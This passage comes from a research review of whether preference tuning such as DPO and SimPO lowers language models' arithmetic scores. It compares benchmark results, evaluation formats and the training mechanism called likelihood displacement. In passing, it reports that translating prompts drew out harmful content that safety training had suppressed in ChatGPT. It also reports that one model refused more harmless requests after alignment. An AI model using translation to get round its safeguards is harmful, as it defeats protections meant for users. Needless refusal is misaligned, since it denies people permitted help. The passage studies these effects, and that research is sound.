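Saeidi and colleagues had found a gain from DPO on the same kind of model. They used $\beta=0.1$, while Liu and colleagues used 0.01, a value that ties the model much more loosely to the reference model. That may explain the opposite results, though the two studies also differ in batch size.

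On Llama-3-Instruct the drop all but vanished. Liu and colleagues measured 75.7 before DPO and 75.4 after it, a difference of about four questions. Meng and colleagues' first experiment had gone from 68.69 to 49.81. At least three things differ between the two:

- **Preference labels.** Meng and colleagues' first round used PairRM to choose the pairs, and Liu and colleagues used pairs chosen by ArmoRM.
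- **Learning rate.** Both groups searched the same four values for each loss and kept the best, but they need not have settled on the same one for DPO.
- **Evaluation code.** Both ran the tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, but the untuned Llama scored seven points higher on GSM8K in Liu and colleagues' version and 20 points lower on HellaSwag.

The labels cannot explain everything, because DPO still ended at 54.51 when Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with ArmoRM. The two papers do not establish which difference mattered. Both groups may even have tested the same DPO model. Meng and colleagues published the weights from their second round, and Liu and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO match that round to the decimal. But Liu and colleagues report an Arena-Hard win rate of 33.1, not 35.2, and do not link to those weights. They may have copied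 the AlpacaEval 2 figures and trained their own DPO model.

### The same weights, different scores

The evidence on scoring is better for SimPO. Liu and colleagues link to the SimPO model from Meng and colleagues' second round, so the two groups apparently tested the same weights. Meng and colleagues later retested that model with WildEval's *ZeroEval*, which gives no worked examples and prompts the model to return its reasoning and answer in JSON.

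| Test | Llama-3-Instruct before tuning | After SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, five worked examples | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.0 |
| Meng and colleagues, ZeroEval | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, leaderboard code | 75.7 | 70.7 | −5.0 |

The measured alignment tax on one model therefore ranges from 5 to 21 points, depending on the test. A GSM8K score is close to a lower bound on what a model can do, since few right answers come from luck. If the tuned model can solve 70.7% of the problems under one set-up, most of the extra failures under the other two are not due to lost arithmetic skill. The remaining five points are about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance and may be a real loss.

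The MMLU scores also suggest that the output format contributed to the decline. When the same SimPO model only had to pick from the supplied answers, its score fell by about half a point, from 67.06 to 66.51. In ZeroEval's version, where it had to write out its reasoning and answer in JSON, the score fell from 61.7 to 54.9. A model is unlikely to forget facts only when it has to write them in JSON. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a third-party summary of the project, warns that the second-round Llama models may struggle to produce structured output. Malformed JSON would lower both ZeroEval scores without any loss of arithmetic or knowledge. Meng and colleagues called the decline catastrophic forgetting, but they did not report how many answers the program failed to read, which would have directly tested whether formatting was the cause.

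A third group's results point the same way, once the figures are sorted by origin. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, proposed a simplified SimPO that ignores a pair altogether once the chosen answer's lead passes a threshold. They published GSM8K scores for Llama-3-Instruct on both versions of the preference data. For the first version, with PairRM labels, every score except their own is identical to Meng and colleagues' to the second decimal. RePO scored 66.49, against 50.72 for SimPO and 49.81 for DPO, which looks like a large advantage. (The accompanying text, oddly, describes 66.49 as lower than SimPO's score.)

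For the second version, which uses ArmoRM labels, the scores for the untuned model, RRHF and SLiC-HF again come from Meng and colleagues, and the other scores are new.

| Loss | Likelihood term | Meng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 68.69 | 75.7 | 68.69 |
| DPO | no | 54.51 | 75.4 | 73.01 |
| IPO | no | 56.33 | – | 76.12 |
| KTO | no | 66.41 | 77.5 | 76.42 |
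| R-DPO | no | 52.99 | – | 75.36 |
| SimPO | no | 55.65 | 70.7 | 71.34 |
| FocalPO | no | – | 72.6 | – |
| RePO | no | – | – | 69.37 |
| CPO | yes | 67.78 | – | 75.28 |
| ORPO | yes | 66.72 | 75.3 | 75.13 |

The newly tested losses almost certainly did not all improve arithmetic, even though their scores in the table's last column are all above the starting score of 68.69. Wu and colleagues' new scores are within 2.4 points of Liu and colleagues' on all four losses that both groups tested, so the two groups probably scored their models similarly. The fair starting point would then be near 75.7. Measured from there, IPO, KTO, R-DPO, CPO and ORPO left the score about where it was, DPO lowered it by an amount that could be chance, and SimPO and RePO lowered it by roughly four and six points. RePO's apparent advantage on the first version of the data is also doubtful, because its score may come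 from the more generous scoring method and its rivals' scores from the stricter one.

The gap between Meng and colleagues' scores and Wu and colleagues' also varies with the loss. It is 7.5 points for CPO and 8.4 for ORPO, which both include a likelihood term. The untuned model's scores in Meng and colleagues' test and Liu and colleagues' differ by a similar amount, seven points. The gap is larger for the losses without a likelihood term, at 10 points for KTO, 16 for SimPO, 18.5 for DPO, 20 for IPO and 22 for R-DPO. The likelihood term seemed to protect arithmetic in Meng and colleagues' experiments, but it may partly have protected the format of the answers, since a model that stays close to its old way of writing is more likely to end a solution as the scorer expects. This is an inference from published scores, and better training could also account for part of the gap. Wu and colleagues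 wrote that software changes had forced them to reimplement SimPO, so at least some of their models have different weights.

None of the three groups states whether it used strict or flexible extraction for these scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in research on newer reasoning models, where many evaluations lacked sufficient transparency, robustness and statistical grounding.

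### Learning rate and the Gemma 2 results

Factors other than the scoring method also affect the results. After releasing the Llama models, Meng and colleagues received many reports of lower scores on GSM8K and MMLU, so they retrained Llama-3-Instruct at lower learning rates. ZeroEval scored every model the same way.

| Llama-3-Instruct | Chat win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
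| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At half the released model's learning rate, SimPO achieved about two thirds of the gain in chat and lowered the GSM8K score by 1.5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. At the full rate, the chat win rate was nine points higher than at half the rate, and the GSM8K score was almost 20 points lower. The damage therefore sets in somewhere between the two rates, rather than growing in proportion to the chat improvement.

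A lower learning rate may preserve arithmetic as well as adding a likelihood term does, with a similar loss in chat performance, but the two trials used different tests. SimPO with a likelihood term reached a chat win rate of 41.4 and ended 4.6 points below the starting GSM8K score on the test with five worked examples. Plain SimPO reached win rates of 38.8 and 44.6 and lost no more than 1.5 points on ZeroEval in either case.

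Meng and colleagues found no decline in Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, at any learning rate they tried. They built the preference pairs as in their second round with Llama. Gemma's GSM8K score was 87.4 before tuning, 88.5 after DPO and 88.0 after SimPO, and changes of about one point at this level are noise. The results appear in a later version of the SimPO paper and in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, by Meng, Xia and Chen. The model card doesn't describe the test, but the paper gives the same figures under ZeroEval, so Gemma had to solve the problems without examples and reply in JSON, as Llama did.

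princeton-nlp's *gemma-2-9b-it-DPO Model Card* gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the DPO model, which is the range where Llama was also safe. The SimPO runs are the better comparison. They went up to 10⁻⁶, the rate at which Llama lost 21 points, and Gemma finished at 87.4, exactly where it had started. Its chat win rate rose from 51.1 to 71.0 in that run, so the tuning had certainly taken effect.

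The lengths of the answers suggest that the changes in Gemma's chat answers did not carry over to its mathematics answers. After DPO its chat answers were 28% longer, but its GSM8K answers were the same length as before. After SimPO its chat answers were 17% longer and its GSM8K answers 14% shorter, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Meng and colleagues suspected some underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 checkpoints and left it for others to investigate. The Gemma results show that this recipe does not damage arithmetic in every model, and that not every model tuned this way fails at JSON.

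### Attempts to recover a lost skill

Rescoring can find correct answers that a scoring program missed. Researchers have tested whether a model that gives wrong answers still has the skill by trying to restore the skill without reteaching it.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that a model first implicitly works out what task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this guess towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model would then still have the old skill but not apply it. To test this, they rewrote prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same skill. In small networks trained on regression problems, rescaling the numbers in the prompt brought back part of the lost performance. For language models, whose fine-tuning data are mostly English, they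 translated the prompt into another language. Instruction tuning had weakened the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and translation recovered some of it. Translation also recovered some of the reasoning about ordinary language that a model had lost through fine-tuning on code, and drew out harmful content that safety training had suppressed in ChatGPT.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the models on a different task until the first skill seemed to be gone. Probes, small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations, could often still find the information that the old skill needed. Removing a few components could restore the old behaviour,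 and so could a few updates of retraining on the original task. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves.

If preference tuning works in the same way, a new prompt or brief retraining should reverse much of a GSM8K drop. The SimPO model's scores of 55.65 and 70.7 under two versions of the test seem to be an accidental example of recovery through a new prompt. But the analogy is loose. Jain and colleagues' models were tiny and their tasks artificial. ChatGPT is the one clearly preference-tuned system among these cases, and it recovered behaviour that its developers had deliberately suppressed, not a skill that had faded as a side effect. A chat model that improves after 50 updates on word problems may be recovering an old skill or learning quickly, and the only way to tell is to compare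 it with the reference model after the same 50 updates.

Another test, which takes less work, is to draw many answers to each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. At $q=0.1$, a single attempt will usually fail, but 50 attempts will include a correct answer with probability 0.995. A tuned model that does worse than its reference model on one attempt and equally well on 50 has become less reliable, but it can still produce the solutions. GSM8K is poorly suited to this test when $k$ is very large. In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama-2-7B model reached 97.7% when they counted the best of 256 answers, which leaves almost no room for a difference between two models. With so many attempts,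 a model is also more likely to reach the correct final number by luck.

The SimPO, FocalPO and RePO papers don't include any of these recovery experiments, and neither does the closest work from 2025. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared tuned and untuned models over many attempts per problem. The tuned models did better on a single attempt, but the untuned ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. However, that training rewarded correct answers rather than preferred ones, so the result can't show what a preference-tuned model has kept.

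*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) applies a method called partial adaptation to released chat models, many of them preference-tuned. The method treats everything that tuning added to the pretrained weights $\mathbf{W_B}$ as an adapter $\mathbf{A}$ and reduces its strength, giving $\mathbf{W_B}+\lambda\mathbf{A}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) had earlier improved a model's question answering this way, and they took the gain as support for their conjecture that instruction tuning degrades knowledge from pretraining. The method is a flawed test for hidden skills because any $\lambda$ below 1 mixes the pretrained weights back in. A higher score might mean that the tuned model still had the skill, or that the pretrained weights restored it.

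## What developers report about the models they released

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and public preference data. Developers' own reports cover larger systems, trained with the recipes the companies actually used, and some give scores from before and after preference tuning. These reports can show whether a loss occurs at full scale, but they are weaker evidence about its cause because developers often keep part of their data and methods secret, change several things between checkpoints, and choose which scores to publish.

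### Model size at Anthropic

Anthropic tuned models of several sizes with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method described earlier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the models before and after tuning on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models lost accuracy on many of the tests, which the researchers called a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except TriviaQA, which measures factual recall, when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when it did.

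None of the seven is a dedicated arithmetic test. The paper's closest parallel to arithmetic is programming, where answers are also right or wrong and the preference data offered almost no practice. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training on conversations. They then tested the models on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions and runs them to check that they work. Again the small models got worse and the large ones got better. The 52-billion-parameter model also improved when it had up to 100 attempts at each problem, so tuning had not narrowed the set of problems it could solve. But the gains were modest, and a prompt with a few code examples helped the untuned model slightly more than RLHF did.

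Bai and colleagues thought that size helped because larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting. Another possible reason they noted is that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data resembled what the large models already wrote and may have suited the small ones less well. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, they did not mix pretraining text into the training, so such mixing cannot explain the large models' results.

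The researchers warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This warning applies to much of the evidence from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. However, the model size at which losses turned into gains in 2022 may differ for newer models, which developers train on far more text.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI made a similar comparison in an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), giving the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model and to the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

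The average conceals a good deal of movement. Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. Advanced Placement (AP) Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. But many of the exams are short, and the drop in microeconomics amounts to four questions out of 30. For the six exams in mathematics and statistics, the published percentages and question counts give these numbers of correct answers:

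| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 53 | 50 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 23 | 27 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 30 | 26 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 24 | 25 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 233 | 142 | 142 |

The totals are identical, partly by luck, since 233 questions are too few to rule out a real change of several points in either direction. The results do rule out a drop close to the 19 points that Meng and colleagues measured on Llama-3-Instruct after DPO. The prompts contained worked explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter, so these exams test more than recognising the right option. OpenAI left out the questions with free-form answers because its sampling method for them probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

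The same report gives GPT-4 a score of 92.0% on GSM8K, but that score is for the base model, before RLHF. OpenAI had also included the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's best-known arithmetic score therefore doesn't show how preference tuning affected the chat model.

### The dispute over ChatGPT and prime numbers

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to show that ChatGPT was rapidly getting worse at arithmetic. The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered side by side to programmers. One task was to decide whether a number such as 17077 is prime, after thinking step by step. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the original result: GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

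All 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model could score 100% without any arithmetic by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the default guess had flipped and that the study provided no evidence that the models had lost a capability. They also noticed that the March version of GPT-4 would list a number's possible divisors and then call it prime without dividing by any of them.

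A later version of the study adds 500 composites to the test. Its published breakdown gives these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Primes (of 500) | Composites (of 500) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 74 | 422 | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 434 | 328 | 76.2% |

GPT-4's accuracy now falls by 33 points instead of 95. That is still a large drop, and a change in the model's default guess cannot explain all of it. The March model distinguished many of the primes from the composites, but the June model called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, so its answers contained almost no information about which were prime.

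The two groups disagreed about the March model because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Checking only the last digit would have caught roughly 337 of 500, and the March model caught 352. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, so this check would have caught none of theirs. The March model could evidently spot an easy factor, but these results give little reason to think that it could carry out all the divisions needed. It sometimes missed even easy factors, claiming in one answer that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

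Most of the decline depended on whether the model wrote out its work. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, about the length of "[No]", even though the prompt still asked for steps. When the researchers removed that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of under nine points, compared with 33 points when the prompt included it.

A second task in the later version shows the same thing more clearly, because its answer is a count rather than a yes or no. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers there were in short intervals. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy, since 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

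| GPT-4 on happy numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Prompt does not ask for steps | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped following the instruction that made the March version accurate, and its answers averaged 10 characters instead of more than 2,000. It seems more likely that the June model still had the skill but wasn't using it than that it had lost it, although only a prompt that got it to write out its steps could confirm this. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) similarly described the episode as a change in behaviour that called for slightly different prompts.

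The form of an answer can greatly affect a model's programming score. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, compared with 52% for the earlier version.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company changed between March and June, although people often cite the dispute as a case of tuning that damaged a model. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to fine-tuning, since companies do not repeat the costly pretraining for a routine update. That is plausible, but fine-tuning includes many methods besides preference tuning. In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023), Zou called the systems "black-box models" and said that the researchers did not know how the model or its training data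 had changed. OpenAI denied having degraded GPT-4, but the Genetic Literacy Project reported that OpenAI employees acknowledged on 20 July that performance might have got worse on some tasks while most measures improved.

### Qwen3 stage by stage

Scores from each stage of training can show where a loss begins, unlike a comparison of two released versions. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team published these scores for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. After pretraining, the model went through four more stages of training, starting with supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.

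The third stage, which the team called thinking mode fusion, was more supervised fine-tuning. It taught the model to answer either directly or in a "thinking" mode, with long reasoning before the reply. The fourth stage was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Its rewards came from fixed rules, a judge model with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Training with the reward model was the only preference tuning in the four stages.

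These are the scores in thinking mode after the second, third and fourth stages:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

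The Qwen team acknowledged that scores fell on AIME and LiveCodeBench. They conjectured that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and they accepted the declines to make the model more versatile. The gains were considerably larger, at 12 points on IFEval and 7 on Arena-Hard.

For mathematics, though, 1.9 of the 2.4 points were lost during mode fusion, before any preference reward entered the training. The team had tried to protect the model's performance in that stage by taking the thinking-mode examples from its own earlier solutions. The half-point drop during general reinforcement learning is too small to distinguish from noise. Each AIME score averages 64 attempts at 30 problems, or 1,920 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 0.9 points for each score and 1.2 for a difference. Programming lost slightly more in the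 last stage than in the one before, but that stage mixed different kinds of reward, so we cannot attribute the loss to the preference model specifically.

Other results in the report also count against a general rule of decline. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B's AIME score rose from 28.5 to 31.0 during the last stage. The largest model in the family, with 235 billion parameters, scored 85.1 on AIME 2024 after reasoning RL and 85.7 in its final form, so the later training does not seem to have lowered its score on this test. The Qwen team published the full stage-by-stage comparison only for the 32-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether size protected the larger model or the two differed by chance.

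### Stage scores in 2026 reports

Other developers have since published similar figures, some of which show a rise. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports AIME 2026 scores of 47 after an intermediate stage of training, 53 after supervised fine-tuning and 70 after a stage labelled APO. APO probably stands for anchored preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. The developers said this stage brought the most pronounced improvement, especially on reasoning tasks.

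The AIME figures match 14, 16 and 21 correct answers out of 30, which suggests that the model attempted each problem once. If so, it solved five more problems after the last stage, and chance could explain that gain. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 50.7 to 57.3, which is firmer evidence because the test has thousands of questions. The last stage evidently did no general harm. However, the developers presented only three benchmarks, which they described as a small representative set, so these results would not show a loss on another test.

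*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a larger gain that was partly a matter of format. It compares Evon, a model built mainly for Indian languages, before and after a round of reinforcement learning. MATH rose from 48.69 to 84.76 and GSM8K from 85.75 to 94.31, while AIME 2025 barely moved, from 72.92 to 74.38. A model that can solve 73% of AIME problems can surely solve more than half of MATH, which is generally easier. The developers explain that the MATH gain reflects both how often the model produced an answer at all and how often that answer was right. The MATH score before reinforcement learning therefore understated the model's mathematical ability.

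The order of training stages also matters. *Jais 3* (2026), an account of a model centred on Arabic, describes a short preference stage aimed narrowly at stopping the model from getting stuck in repetition. It cut the average rate of such loops from 13.8% to 1.2%. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards came afterwards and included mathematics, so it could have repaired any damage from the preference stage before release. A good final score for such a model is therefore weak evidence about whether the preference stage did harm.

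The developers of Apertus, an open model family, used a different order, with reinforcement learning first, then DPO, then a further round of alignment to a written charter. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports test results for models of two sizes after each stage, so that comparing consecutive stages would isolate the effect of each one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning shortened the average chat answer from 367 to 253 tokens, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. Refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones also rose sharply over the alignment stages.

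Either change alone could affect a mathematics score. Testing after every stage also does not replace a control model given the same amount of further training on other data, which most of the smaller studies lacked.

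## How the training loss can make correct calculations less likely

The preference loss itself may be one cause of the decline in arithmetic. DPO rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even as both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer is a correct calculation, training can therefore reduce the loss and still leave the model less likely to write that calculation. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

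### A lower loss with a less likely answer

Suppose the chosen answer to the bakery problem is "14 × 12 = 168. 168 + 29 = 197." and the rejected answer is the same except that it ends in 187. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It is negative and drops as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −10 to the right answer and −11 to the wrong one. The table compares the start of training with three possible outcomes, all at $\beta=0.1$.

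| Right answer | Wrong answer | DPO loss | Right answer compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (start) | −11 (start) | 0.69 | – |
| −6 | −17 | 0.31 | 55 times more likely |
| −10 | −21 | 0.31 | unchanged |
| −14 | −25 | 0.31 | 55 times less likely |

In the last row, the right answer's log-probability has fallen by 4 and the wrong one's by 14, so the lead has grown by 10. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)$, or about 0.31. The wrong answer is now over a million times less likely than before, but the right one is also about 55 times less likely ($e^4$). The loss is the same in all three outcomes because it depends only on the lead.

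A 55-fold fall may still do little harm, because it applies to one exact wording. At the start, the model would write that wording only about once in 22,000 attempts, and it could reach 197 in many other ways. If the answer has 20 tokens and the fall is spread evenly over them, each token keeps 82% of its probability. If the whole fall is in the token for the product, the model will rarely write 168 at that point. The log-probability of the whole answer is the same in both cases.

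### How one update can lower both answers

It may seem odd that a loss designed to raise the chosen answer can lower it. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, write out the gradient, which determines each update to the weights. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ as the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,(g_w-g_l)\big],$$

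where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are $\beta$ times the changes in those log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ sets the size of the update. It is 0.5 at the start of the bakery example and 0.27 in the last row, so training would keep pushing. The final bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight. Nothing in the formula checks whether the chosen answer's probability actually rises.

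Raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's change the same weights, so they can interfere. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small step in the direction $g_w-g_l$ changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$, and the rejected one's in proportion to $g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$. If $\|g_w\|^2=1$, $\|g_l\|^2=4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.5$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.5 units and the rejected one's by −2.5, so both fall while the gap grows by 2. Both can fall only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger.

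*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs in which these conditions seem likely. According to Razin and colleagues, it analysed answers that differ by a single token and suggested that a small edit distance (few changes between the answers) causes displacement. For example, the chosen answer might be "2 + 2 = 4 apples in total" and the rejected one "2 + 2 = 5 apples in total". The opening "2 + 2 =" is the same in both, so its contributions to the gradient cancel. At the next token, the loss raises the probability of 4 and lowers that of 5, as intended.

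The problem arises in the words after the differing number, where the loss pushes "apples in total" up when it follows 4 and down when it follows 5. The push on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. If "apples" has a probability of 0.9 after 4 and 0.7 after 5, the downward push is three times as large as the upward push (0.3 versus 0.1). The network processes the two nearly identical contexts similarly, so much of the downward push also reaches "apples" after 4. In a longer solution, the words after the first difference would include the rest of the calculation.

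Yan, Miao and colleagues explain the fall differently in *3D-Properties* (2025). They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the derivative for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. By the last row of the bakery table, this factor has grown from 2.7 to about 60,000. They conclude that DPO gradually stops controlling the probability of the chosen answer and only lowers that of the rejected one, while probability spreads to answers outside the data. In a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers, the probability of the chosen answers rose at first, then fell as the unseen answers became more likely.

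That factor overstates the imbalance in a real language model. The gradient formula gives equal weight to raising the chosen answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. Yan and colleagues note in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size. Interference between similar answers is therefore a more convincing explanation than a vanishing push on the chosen answer.

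### Where the lost probability goes

When both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those other answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see which occurs, they tested a simple case in which each prompt gave a statement and the model had to reply with a single token, such as "Yes", "No" or "Never". They fine-tuned three small models on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this for ten prompts.

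The chosen word lost probability in every setting. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". These answers have no later tokens, so the one-token argument about "apples in total" cannot explain these drops.

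Razin and colleagues base their explanation on the vectors that a model's output layer stores, one for each token. Training on a pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also makes any other token whose vector points that way more likely. Suppose the chosen token is "No", with the vector (−1, 1), and the rejected token is "Never", with (−2, 1). Subtracting removes what the two negative words have in common and leaves (1, 0), which points towards "Yes" at (1, 1). Razin and colleagues did not test this with digits, so it remains a guess that training a model to prefer 4 to 5 could make some other wrong number more likely.

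For longer answers, they derived a score that predicts displacement from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes before writing each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as the interference condition above, and a higher score means more displacement. The researchers tested it on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B and two smaller models. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Groups ranked by edit distance showed no such pattern, and their chosen answers mostly became more likely. Displacement therefore depends on the answers' similarity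 inside the model rather than in the text. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer also tended to be longer than the chosen one, which fits the requirement for a larger rejected gradient.

The clearest harm came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researchers suspected that displacement, the drop in the probability of preferred answers, is often benign in ordinary chat tuning, because DPO has improved instruction following and benchmark scores in that setting.

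### Falling likelihood and the alignment tax

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Won, Kim and Kim (2024) looked for a link between displacement and the alignment tax on chat data. For this course project at KAIST, a South Korean university, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and then applied DPO with pairs from Magpie-Pro, a synthetic instruction dataset. They used four values of $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.2 and trained for five passes through the data. After each pass, they recorded the log-probability of the chosen answers and the accuracy on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K.

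The tax is the average percentage by which accuracy fell, so a benchmark that drops from 40 to 30 counts as a 25% loss. The tax grew as the chosen answers became less likely. At the best pass for each setting, it was 14.6% with $\beta=0.2$, 19.3% with $\beta=0.1$, 22.6% with $\beta=0.05$ and 23.3% with $\beta=0.02$.

This is a correlation, and the obvious alternative explanation is that a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, which could lower both the chosen answers' probability and the benchmark scores without one causing the other. The measure also counts any improvement on a benchmark as zero, so random variation alone would produce some tax. The average doesn't show the result for GSM8K, the only arithmetic test of the eight, separately. Won and colleagues suspected that the model was forgetting facts contained in the chosen answers, which would be different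 from losing the ability to multiply.

### Tests on maths pairs

The mechanism should be easiest to see when the chosen answers are correct solutions. Xu and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. All four had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The table gives GSM8K scores for plain DPO and two methods that treat the steps of a solution separately.

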